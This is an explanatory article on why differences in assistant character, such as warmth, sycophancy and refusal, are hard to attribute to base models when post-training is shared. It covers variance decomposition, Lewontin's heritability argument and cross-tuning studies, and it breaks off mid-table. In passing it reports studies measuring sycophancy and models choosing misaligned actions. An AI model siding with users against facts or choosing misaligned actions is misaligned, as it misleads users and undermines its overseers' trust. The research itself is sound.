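# Confounds when attributing character differences to base models under a shared post-training recipe

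## What a cross-base comparison is and what it is meant to show

In a cross-base comparison, researchers start with two or more base models, which are large language models that have been pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. They give each one the same further training (post-training) and compare the resulting assistants. If one assistant is warmer, flatters its users more, or refuses more requests, the researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, since the post-training was the same. This inference is often weak, because base models from different developers differ in much besides the text they were trained on.

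### How developers train an assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that good prediction requires some model of the people in the text. To continue a forum thread, for example, a system has to simulate the participants' aims, style and temperament. They argue that post-training selects and refines one such simulated character, the Assistant. On that view, an assistant's character draws on raw material from the pretraining text, though they are unsure how complete the account is.

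Late in pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller body of selected data, often including synthetic questions and answers, in a stage called mid-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then mid-trained them on 100 billion more. It included instruction data and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the models for post-training. After a short stage on long documents (50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model), Ai2 released the result as the base model.

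So a base model can have seen many instructions before post-training begins. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a stronger case, mid-training on records of AI agents at work in which only the assistant's turns count towards the training loss. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, works the same way, so "mid-training" here describes when the training happens more than what kind of training it is.

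Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the change by giving two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 post-trained from that base, answers in two sentences and stops.

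Three methods do most of this work. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer trains the model to reproduce example responses, token by token. Lambert credits this stage with format and basic instruction-following. Preference tuning comes next, and Lambert ties it largely to style. Its commonest open form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to a prompt *x*, a preferred one *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected one *y<sub>l</sub>*, and minimises

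$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to movement away from the reference. The error shrinks as the model moves towards the preferred response *relative to its own starting point*. DPO on identical pairs therefore doesn't give two base models a common target.

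Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Lambert says it mainly improves performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. But Ettinger and colleagues also used it on general chat, where it could plausibly affect the model's manner.

A post-training recipe is the data, methods, settings and order of the post-training stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how much this covers by reconstructing the late training of OLMo 2 1B, a small earlier Ai2 model. Each stage has a starting checkpoint, a dataset fixed to an exact version, an objective and an optimizer. DPO starts from the final SFT model and uses β = 5. Reinforcement learning runs twice, on two datasets, with a coefficient of 0.01 on the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Researchers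 who write that two models had "the same recipe" may mean that all of these details matched, or only that the datasets did.

### Character as something to measure

Character here means a model's stable tendencies in manner, values and self-description. Interconnects' *Character training* focuses on manner, describing character training as work on how a model responds rather than on the content. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply recommends practice, sleep and less worrying, while a warm one acknowledges the stress before offering fairly similar advice.

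Researchers have several ways to quantify such impressions. *Open Character Training* (2025) instructs a model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, and compares which traits the model expresses before and after training. To test how much the wording matters, the paper also tells the model to choose the trait that feels most like itself or, in another variant, to choose at random. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead uses TRAIT, a questionnaire of eight thousand multiple-choice questions on the Big Five personality traits plus Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The score depends on which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so the test works on base models that cannot yet hold a conversation.

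*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict, and found systematic differences in how model families rank the values. A cross-base comparison is meant to explain such differences. Testing these twelve models can't show whether pretraining or post-training caused the differences, because the developers used different pretraining and different post-training.

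Sycophancy is the tendency to side with the user against the facts. Because an average score can hide which questions a model gives way on, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) records the results item by item and checks that the pattern holds when the order of the answers changes. Researchers measure refusal by counting the requests that a model declines, or they measure the reverse. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, reports an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. Measures of self-description are less standardised. Marks and colleagues collect cases such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing of "our ancestors" in an explanation of sugar cravings, and a researcher could count how often a model describes itself as human.

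### The inference

Written out, the reasoning of a cross-base comparison runs like this:

1. Researchers apply one recipe to base models A and B.
2. They put the same questions to both assistants, and the one built on A scores higher on, say, sycophancy.
3. Both models had the same recipe, so the recipe does not explain the gap.
4. Only the base models differed, so the gap comes from them.
5. Pretraining produced the base models, so the gap comes from pretraining, and in particular from the pretraining text.

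Each conclusion in that chain depends on an assumption. A shared recipe can still contribute to the gap if it affects the two models differently, which statisticians call an interaction. The gap may also be due to chance in one training run. And it may come from the base models' architecture, size and tokenizer as well as their training text.

Ai2 has come close to running this comparison with the pretraining data held constant. Olmo Hybrid is a version of Olmo 3 7B with a different architecture and almost the same pretraining data, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports the results of applying most of the Olmo 3 recipe to it. After SFT, the two models tied on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and differed by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat responses. After both went through DPO on identical data, Olmo Hybrid was 13.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 13.4 points behind on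 AIME. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* offers a guess at the reason, which is that the new base is a different enough "student" of the teacher models whose outputs make up much of the training data.

The pretraining text probably did not cause the difference between the two models, though someone who knew only that they shared a post-training recipe would have blamed it. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Olmo Hybrid used a slightly improved data mix and a different learning-rate schedule, and the first SFT stage gained some tool-use data. The scores were also sensitive to software settings at test time. The team ran no safety evaluations, so AlpacaEval is the closest available measure of character.

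### Why the answer matters

A developer who dislikes a trait in an assistant can change the post-training or the pretraining data, but redoing pretraining takes much longer. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days for the base model, including mid-training, and about nine for post-training. A developer can therefore correct a fault in days if character comes from post-training, but has to start by changing the corpus if it comes from pretraining. Marks and colleagues recommend one such change, adding positive portrayals of AI to training data.

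Existing evidence is mixed on whether character comes more from the base model or from post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that internal directions corresponding to traits form within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and still largely work for steering the finished assistant. Post-training, especially DPO, changes how strongly the traits show. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a model exposed to its intended persona from the first token of pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of values at the end of pretraining, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Most of the difference emerged only after a post-training stage designed to bring the persona out. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* suggests a larger role for post-training. A model's DPO checkpoint predicts most of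 the items on which the final model gives in, a sibling model from the same base predicts far fewer, and the base model is the worst predictor.

Researchers can also change the training text directly. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) continued the pretraining of one model, Llama-3-8B, on different mixtures of biomedical, legal, literary and other writing to produce eleven "characters". That design keeps size and tokenizer fixed, but it tests only the effect of text added after the original pretraining. A cross-base comparison covers whole pretraining runs, and it costs little because the base models already exist.

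### What a confound is, in one pair of models

A confound is something that differs along with the cause under study and could produce the same effect. Suppose researchers apply the same recipe to Olmo Hybrid 7B and to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and the Qwen-based assistant comes out warmer. The two base models are well matched for a pair from different developers. Both have 32 layers and alternate three recurrent layers with one attention layer. The recurrent layers, of a type called gated DeltaNet, carry a running summary of the text, while the attention layers look back at earlier tokens directly.

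The differences in the table come mainly from Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* and Qwen's card for its model. The Olmo vocabulary figure comes from ArchSpace-Collection's *OLMo 3 1B Baseline*, a retraining of a smaller Olmo 3.

| | Olmo Hybrid 7B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion |
| Width of the network | 3,840 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads (query / key-value) | 30 / 30, size 128 | 16 / 4, size 256 |
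| DeltaNet heads | 30 | 32 for values, 16 for queries and keys |
| Vocabulary | 100,278 tokens | 248,320 tokens, with padding |
| Input | text | text and images |
| Languages | English | 201 languages and dialects |
| Context length | 65,536 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Prediction target | next token | several tokens ahead as well |
| Amount of training | 5.5 trillion tokens, then 150 billion | no figure |
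| Data cutoff | December 2024 | no date |
| Merging of separate runs | two mid-training runs | no mention |
| Chat markers | no mention | already trained |
| Instruction data before release | 6% of mid-training | no figure |

Some of these rows, namely languages, images and the amount of text, describe pretraining itself. They are alternative explanations only if the claim is about what the corpus contained on a topic such as kindness or assistants. The vocabulary, by contrast, belongs to the tokenizer, the fixed procedure that splits text into the units a model reads and writes. A tokenizer with two and a half times as many entries will split the same training conversation differently.

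The last two rows cause the most trouble for a claim about character. A chat template is the set of markers, sometimes with a default system prompt, that wrap a conversation before the model processes it. Qwen trained the markers of its official template in advance so that developers could fine-tune the model efficiently. A base model's exposure to instruction data is harder to establish. Ai2 reports that its mid-training mix included 14% questions and answers and 8% worked reasoning besides the 6% of instruction data, together about 28 billion tokens. Qwen calls its model "pre-trained only" but lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" further down the same card. One user asked Qwen whether the model had received any assistant-style training, because that would confound independent work on post-training.

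An older pair has the same problem. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-8B-Base lists pretraining as the only stage, which makes the comparison look cleaner, but Qwen trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Olmo 3 7B, and gave it 36 layers to Olmo's 32.

Five confounds recur across such comparisons. A model's size and tokenizer can change how much it learns from a given set of examples, regardless of what its pretraining text contained. Training settings that suit one base model can leave another under- or overtrained, which is why Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT alone. A chat template can trigger assistant behaviour in a model already trained on its markers but have little effect on one that wasn't. Earlier instruction data can give a base model some of an assistant's character before the shared recipe begins. Noise from random training seeds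 and from measurement can produce a gap as large as the one researchers want to explain.

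## What pretraining's share of character can mean

The share of an assistant's character that comes from pretraining can mean three things. The text effect is the difference the pretraining text makes when everything else about the model is held fixed. The whole-base effect is the difference made by starting from one base model rather than another, including differences in text, architecture, tokenizer and size. The variance share is the proportion of the variation in character across a set of assistants that is associated with the base model. These three measures can differ greatly even for the same models.

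### The text, the whole base model and the variation

Researchers have to pretrain models themselves to measure a text effect. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI systems. For one model, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. Every model then went through identical SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The models had the same size, architecture and tokenizer, so none of these can explain the 25-point difference. Such experiments take a lot of compute, with each pretraining run using about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

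The same change to pretraining text can affect models differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares adding statements of the intended persona's values from the first token with adding them only near the end of pretraining. The early start reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 4 percentage points more than the late start in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and by 19 points more in a 3-billion-parameter model that was also trained on five times as much text.

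The whole-base effect matters to a developer choosing what to build on. *Inherited Weights* (2026) defines a model as a bundle of tokenizer, embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network), weights, architecture and training recipe. Anyone who fine-tunes a base model keeps its tokenizer, because replacing it would mean relearning the input layer. Suppose base A picks up a warm manner more readily than base B because its tokenizer splits the training conversations more conveniently. A developer who wants warmth should still choose A, since the tokenizer comes with the base and is part of the cause. But the tokenizer is a confound for a researcher who wants to attribute the difference to A's pretraining text.

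Even a purpose-built experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training text. For *TokSuite* (2025), Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues pretrained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with different tokenizers but the same initial weights, architecture and mix of data. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens. Because tokens vary in length, the model that reads single bytes saw about 100 gigabytes of text, while the one with the Gemma 2 tokenizer saw about 471. Giving every model the same text would have meant different numbers of training steps. Tokenizers also carry traces of text, because developers derive most of them from a corpus. A tokenizer derived from unedited web pages is more likely to have a single token for the misspelling "teh".

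There is also no obvious statistical correction for the tokenizer's influence. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) bases the finding in its title on these fourteen models, among others. Adjusting for vocabulary size, for example, would probably leave much of that influence in place.

Pretraining's share of the variance depends on which models are compared. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three models by how differently the members used phrases that hedge, challenge or correct in replies to forum posts. The measure is zero when the members behave identically. A panel with one assistant each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families scored 0.034. A panel of three assistants built on the same Llama base scored 0.251, about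 seven times as much. This looks like strong evidence that post-training matters more than the base.

One of those three had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a more conventional assistant built on the same base model, the score fell from above the mixed-family panel's to well below it, at 0.005. The score isn't a variance share, but a variance share could also depend on the choice of a single model. Their word-matching detector was also poor at recognising challenges and corrections. The models in the mixed-family panel differed in post-training as well as in base model.

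Researchers disagree about where character comes from partly because they are asking different questions. Trait directions could form early in the pretraining of every base model even if the visible differences among assistants came mostly from post-training. The early directions reported in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* therefore need not contradict the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper, although they seem to.

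### The two-factor model

Statisticians split up such variation with a two-factor model. For the *k*th training run of base model *i* under recipe *j*, the score is

$$Y_{ijk}=\mu+B_i+R_j+(BR)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the mean over all combinations of base and recipe. The main effect of the base, *B<sub>i</sub>*, is its average over all recipes minus μ, and the main effect of the recipe, *R<sub>j</sub>*, is its average over all bases minus μ. The interaction (*BR*)<sub>ij</sub> is the pair's average score minus μ, *B<sub>i</sub>* and *R<sub>j</sub>*. The error ε covers differences between repeated runs and measurement noise.

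Take two base models and two recipes, with warmth scored out of 100 and no error:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Base B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 55 | 45 | 50 |

Both bases average 50, so the main effect of the base is zero. Recipe 1 adds 5 points on average and recipe 2 subtracts 5. From these effects alone, base A under recipe 1 should score 50 + 0 + 5 = 55. It scores 60, so the interaction there is +5. The scores in the other three cells also differ from their predicted values by 5 points, either above or below.

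Each effect's share of the variance is its fraction of the total squared deviation from the mean. The four scores lie 10, 10, 0 and 0 points from the mean, so the total is 200. The recipe accounts for 4 × 5² = 100 of that and the interaction for the other 100. The base's main effect is therefore 0% of the variance, the recipe's is 50% and the interaction is 50%.

A researcher who used only recipe 1 would find base A ahead by 10 points and might well put that down to pretraining. In the terms of the model, the gap is

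$$Y_{A1}-Y_{B1}=(B_A-B_B)+\left[(BR)_{A1}-(BR)_{B1}\right]=0+10$$

If base B had scored 30 under recipe 2 instead of 50, base A would lead by 10 points under both recipes, the interaction would vanish, and the base would account for 20% of the variance and the recipe for 80%. The scores under recipe 1 are 60 and 50 in both cases, so one shared recipe cannot separate a base effect from an interaction. More training runs or a better questionnaire would measure the 10-point gap more precisely but would not show how much of it comes from each. That requires at least one more recipe, as in *Value Drifts* (2025), which crosses four base models with two fine-tuning datasets. With a single recipe, all the variance that isn't error is attributed to the base, because nothing else varied.

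The effect of pretraining text can reverse after post-training. One model in *Alignment Pretraining* was trained on extra documents about AIs behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, against 45% for the ordinary model. After both went through the same SFT and DPO, it chose that action less often than the ordinary model. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

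*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows that the effect of pretraining can depend on the content of the post-training recipe. The experiments used two sets of fine-tuning data with the same prompts, one with answers written to express the persona from pretraining and one with the original answers. The benefit of persona pretraining was smaller with the original answers, so a lab that used only those would have reported a smaller effect of pretraining from the same base models.

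### Lewontin's argument

Researchers can estimate the interaction by using several recipes, but it's still unclear what the resulting shares mean. Geneticists have argued for half a century about the same problem with heritability, which is the proportion of a trait's variance within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.8 for height therefore doesn't mean that genes supply 80% of any one person's height.

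The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the main objection in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, reprinted 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall each man built. Lewontin thought genes and environment usually work together in the second way. Researchers instead divide up the variation in a trait, and he argued that they then mistake this for dividing up its causes.

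His central point is that variance shares are local, meaning that they depend on which genotypes and environments are in the sample and how often each appears. In the example with bases A and B, suppose a study uses ten recipes, of which nine are slight variants of recipe 1 with identical results and the tenth is recipe 2. Base A now averages 58 and base B still averages 50. The base's share rises from 0% to about 47%, and the recipe and the interaction get about 26% each. Both base models respond to each recipe as before, but the researchers have sampled one kind of recipe more heavily, as they might if most open recipes descended from the same few datasets.

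A small share is also ambiguous. Lewontin noted that genetic variance can be low because genes hardly affect a trait, or because everyone in the population has the same relevant genes. Released base models might likewise show a small base share because their developers all used much the same web text. In that case, the share would not measure what a different corpus could do.

A share also does not predict how the variance changes when someone holds a factor fixed. In the original two-by-two example, standardising on one base changes the variance of the scores even though the base's main effect is zero. Using only base A doubles the variance from 50 to 100, because only A's scores change with the recipe, while using only base B reduces it to zero.

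Lewontin worried most about people using heritability to decide whether intervention is worthwhile. Some psychologists had argued that schooling could do little for IQ because IQ was highly heritable. He replied that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change of environment, as with treatable metabolic disorders. By the same reasoning, a trait that varies almost entirely with the base model under today's recipes might still change under a recipe nobody has tried.

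Lewontin allowed one exception, when the effects add. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so its size doesn't depend on the sample. He thought this was rare, and pointed to fruit flies whose survival rankings changed with temperature.

Variance shares for language models do vary in this way, at least for ability and knowledge. In *DEPART* (2026), which analyses multilingual benchmarks, the identity of the model accounts for 66.7% of the variance on language-understanding tasks. On reasoning tasks, the interaction between model and benchmark has the largest reported share, at 46.3%. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests how well a model retrieves 230 facts through different kinds of task. The type of task accounts for 84% of the variance early in pretraining and 3% in the final model. The share for the interaction between fact and task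 also depends on the scoring. It is 21–23% in the post-trained models on a normalised scale and 41% in the final model on raw probabilities. There is no reason to expect the shares for warmth or sycophancy to be more stable.

### What a local share can still do

Philosophers have disputed how widely the objection applies. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, examines Neven Sesardic's reply that a local analysis is still causal. If changing one factor changes another in a particular setting, the first is a cause in that setting, even if the effect would disappear elsewhere. Oftedal accepts this but is more doubtful about Sesardic's further claim that results carry over to similar environments, because it's hard to tell in advance which environments are similar in the ways that matter.

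Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends local estimates more strongly. He points out that nobody has studied sugar consumption under every possible condition, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody can know sugar causes diabetes. How far an estimate generalises is a matter for further evidence. But in his main argument he sets aside cases with a large interaction, and a comparison with one recipe can't rule out a large interaction.

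The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* reports that most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin about human traits, though a few disagree. It also describes a use of heritability that remains valid despite his criticism. Breeders can predict the gain in the next generation by multiplying narrow-sense heritability, which counts only additive genetic effects, by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. If heritability is 0.5 and the parents are 10 centimetres taller than average, breeders can expect offspring about 5 centimetres taller than average, provided the growing conditions stay much the same.

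Cross-base comparisons have a similar legitimate use. A developer committed to recipe 1 who wants a warm assistant should choose base A, and the 10 points are a real consequence of that choice. If the developer may later switch to recipe 2, the same result is a poor basis for choosing. So a gap under one recipe can support choosing a base for that recipe, and perhaps for close variants if someone has checked them, but not the general claim that A's pretraining made it warmer.

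Lewontin wanted to replace variance shares with the norm of reaction, a table or graph of how each genotype turns out in each environment. This is practically impossible for complex human traits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because nobody can raise the same person twice. Language model researchers have a large advantage here because they can copy a base model and train the copies in as many ways as they can afford. The two-by-two table of scores is a small norm of reaction, and it is more useful than the three percentages calculated from it.

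Even a full table would only describe differences between whole base models. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, discusses the same difficulty in crop trials, where much more work is needed to get from observing that varieties differ across locations to identifying the measurable genetic and environmental factors responsible. A researcher who found base A warmer under every recipe would have good evidence of a whole-base effect, but would need models that differ only in their pretraining text to show that the text caused it.

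## Swapping base models and instruction data between them

Training each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets gives four kinds of assistant, enough to distinguish an effect of the base model from an interaction between base model and dataset. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They applied it to the base models and datasets behind two assistants with public training data. The first assistant was built by training OLMo-7B, an early Ai2 model, on Tulu-2, a dataset of multi-turn conversations. The second was Flan-T5, which Google made by fine-tuning its T5-11B model on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks.

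One study that crossed base models with instruction datasets concluded that the models' cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining. *Value Drifts* also crosses base models with datasets, but concludes that SFT data largely sets the models' values.

### Measuring 32 cognitive biases

Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement of the kind psychologists have found in people. They aren't quite character, but they are behavioural tendencies that developers rarely train for on purpose. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) studied three of them and found that instruction tuning typically strengthened them, which made the fine-tuning data a plausible cause.

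OLMo and T5 were good candidates for a swap because fine-tuning had moved them in opposite directions. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, but after fine-tuning the original OLMo assistant scored −0.32 and Flan-T5 scored 0.50. If the instruction data caused this difference, swapping the datasets should swap the scores.

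Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that contains something likely to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the normalised difference between the two answers, from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model erred in the direction people usually do. Thirty of the biases have 1,000 test cases each. Itzhak and colleagues added belief bias and the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a better but uncertain one.

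Each assistant therefore gets a list of 32 scores, its bias vector. Two base models, two datasets and three random seeds per combination gave twelve new assistants to compare.

### Grouping the assistants

If the base model matters most, assistants with the same base should have similar bias vectors. If the instruction data matters most, assistants with the same data should. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the assistants both ways and compared the groupings using the silhouette score, among other measures. For one assistant, the silhouette is

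$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance from the other members of its group and *b* its average distance from the members of the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. To test significance, they shuffled the group labels 100 times and asked whether the real grouping beat 95% of the shuffles. They also ran K-means, an algorithm that looks for two groups without knowing anything about how the models were made.

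| Grouping | Silhouette from 32 bias scores | Silhouette from 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 (significant) | 0.066 (significant) |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 (significant) |
| By K-means | 0.104 (significant) | 0.052 (significant) |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The second column of scores uses a finer description of each assistant, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias. Grouping by base model gives the better score in both columns. K-means on the finer scores also reproduced the division by base model, with two exceptions, so that division is close to the most natural two-way split in the data.

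But all these silhouettes are low. At the level of 32 scores, the average distance was 1.183 between assistants with the same base and 1.327 between assistants with different bases, only 12% more. For instruction data the corresponding gap was 4%. Low silhouettes are expected when each vector contains many noisy scores, and they don't make the ranking wrong. However, a silhouette of 0.104 doesn't mean that the base explains 10.4% of the variation, and the ratio of 0.104 to 0.028 doesn't mean that the base matters almost four times as much.

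The average scores in the appendix to Itzhak and colleagues' paper give a better idea of the sizes. Four biases show how different the patterns can be:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

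The framing effect (a change of answer when only the wording changes) and belief bias both vary with the base model. On belief bias, all six OLMo assistants scored below zero and all six T5 assistants scored above it. Loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) varies with the instruction data, since Tulu-2 produced it in both base models and Flan in neither. Mental accounting (treating money differently according to arbitrary categories) looks like an interaction between base model and instruction data, since Tulu-2 gave the lower score in OLMo and the higher one in T5.

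In the two-factor model of the averages for all 32 biases, the base accounts for about 45% of the variation, the instruction data for 30% and the interaction for 25%. Differences between seeds inflate all three figures. Subtracting the noise implied by the spread among seeds changes the split to roughly 55%, 27% and 18%. The base model therefore has the largest effect, as Itzhak and colleagues say, but the effect of the instruction data is about half as large, which is more than the "only minor adjustments" they attribute to instruction tuning.

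The base effect is also concentrated, with the framing effect and belief bias alone accounting for about 40% of it. Itzhak and colleagues chose these two models partly because they differed in belief bias, and a pair of base models chosen for a contrast will tend to show a larger base effect than a typical pair.

### What else separates OLMo from T5

Even a secure base effect would not show that the pretraining text caused it. T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer, while OLMo is decoder-only and handles both as a single stream. T5 also has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion, uses a different tokenizer, and learned in pretraining to fill in missing stretches of text rather than to continue it. With only two base models, each of these differences coincides with the difference in corpus, so any of them could explain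 why the assistants group by base. Itzhak and colleagues designed the swap to separate the effect of the base from that of the instruction data, and it cannot separate the differences between the bases from one another. They list both tokenization and the make-up of the corpus as factors that future work should examine.

The training settings also vary with the base model, because Itzhak and colleagues searched for them separately for each model, using its original instruction data and one seed. To reduce computation, they trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and four sizes of LoRA update. They dropped weak candidates after 1,000–2,000 steps, mainly based on scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The final settings had to recover at least 85% of the original assistant's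 MMLU improvement.

This was a sensible way to make sure both models learned something, but it matched them on knowledge rather than biases. Other settings came from each model's original recipe. T5 trained for about 16,000 steps on batches of 64 examples and OLMo for about 5,500 steps on batches of 128, so T5 processed roughly 1.0 million examples and OLMo 0.7 million. The two T5 groups therefore had the same amount of training as well as the same base model.

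The limit on answer length may matter more. For T5 it was 128 tokens, which is enough for Flan's short answers but would cut off many of the replies in Tulu-2. T5 may therefore not have been trained on much of the conversational style that distinguishes Tulu-2 from Flan. That could help explain why a plot of the bias vectors showed some separation by instruction data among the OLMo assistants but none among the T5 assistants.

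Itzhak and colleagues also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, so that differences between the datasets' effects would not reflect their sizes. As a result, they used a sample of only about 2% of the data used to fine-tune Flan-T5. The smaller dataset and LoRA could both leave an assistant closer to its base than the original fine-tuning did, which would bias the results towards the conclusion that the base matters most.

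Half of the new assistants had the same base model and data source as an original assistant, so they can be compared with it. Their bias scores, averaged over three seeds, correlated with those of the originals at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations, which Itzhak and colleagues call strong, correspond to only about 24% and 35% of the variation. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.90 on in-group bias (favouring one's own group) and 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.19 on each, though individual seeds varied widely. Those gaps are larger than any that came from swapping the instruction data. The fine-tuning method and the amount of data may therefore matter as much as the choice between these two datasets.

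### The replication with Llama 2 and Mistral

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the grouping with six assistants that other teams had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Three were fine-tuned on Tulu-2 data and three on ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette computed from scenario scores was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by instruction data.

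This comparison deals with several of the objections. Both base models are decoder-only and have about 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on comparing an encoder-decoder with a decoder, or on a large difference in size. All six assistants had full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, so LoRA can't be the only reason that assistants resemble their bases. Fewer rival explanations remain, but the corpus is still only one of the differences between Llama 2 and Mistral.

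With only six models, though, the result could not have reached the usual 5% significance threshold. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would come up by chance one time in ten. Itzhak and colleagues mark none of these scores as significant.

Who trained the models is a further confound. DICE supplied all three Mistral assistants, while the Llama assistants came from Ai2 and the Vicuna project, so grouping the models by base also separates DICE's models from the rest. If DICE chose learning rates or formatted conversations in its own way, the effects would look like effects of Mistral's pretraining. The replication makes a base effect more believable in models of similar design, but it is too small and uneven to measure one.

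### Tracing stances through fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* studies how a model's values change during post-training and deliberately excludes pretraining. The team fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, on two datasets. The English part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 synthetic instructions with answers. All models trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with the same learning rate and batch size, and training could change every weight.

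To measure values, the team asked each model 550 questions, five times each, on eleven contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic, and the team averaged the probabilities it gave to the three stances. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of a sample of 25,000 answers, so the results probably don't depend much on the choice of judge.

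Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. For most topics the drift time on WildChat was 0.09, so the models were close to their new stances within the first tenth of that stage.

The direction of the change depended on the dataset. The table gives the change in the probability of a neutral answer, in percentage points, averaged over the eleven topics:

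| Base model | After WildChat | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | +41 | +2 |
| Llama 3 8B | +41 | +3 |
| Qwen3 4B | +34 | +2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +30 | −2 |

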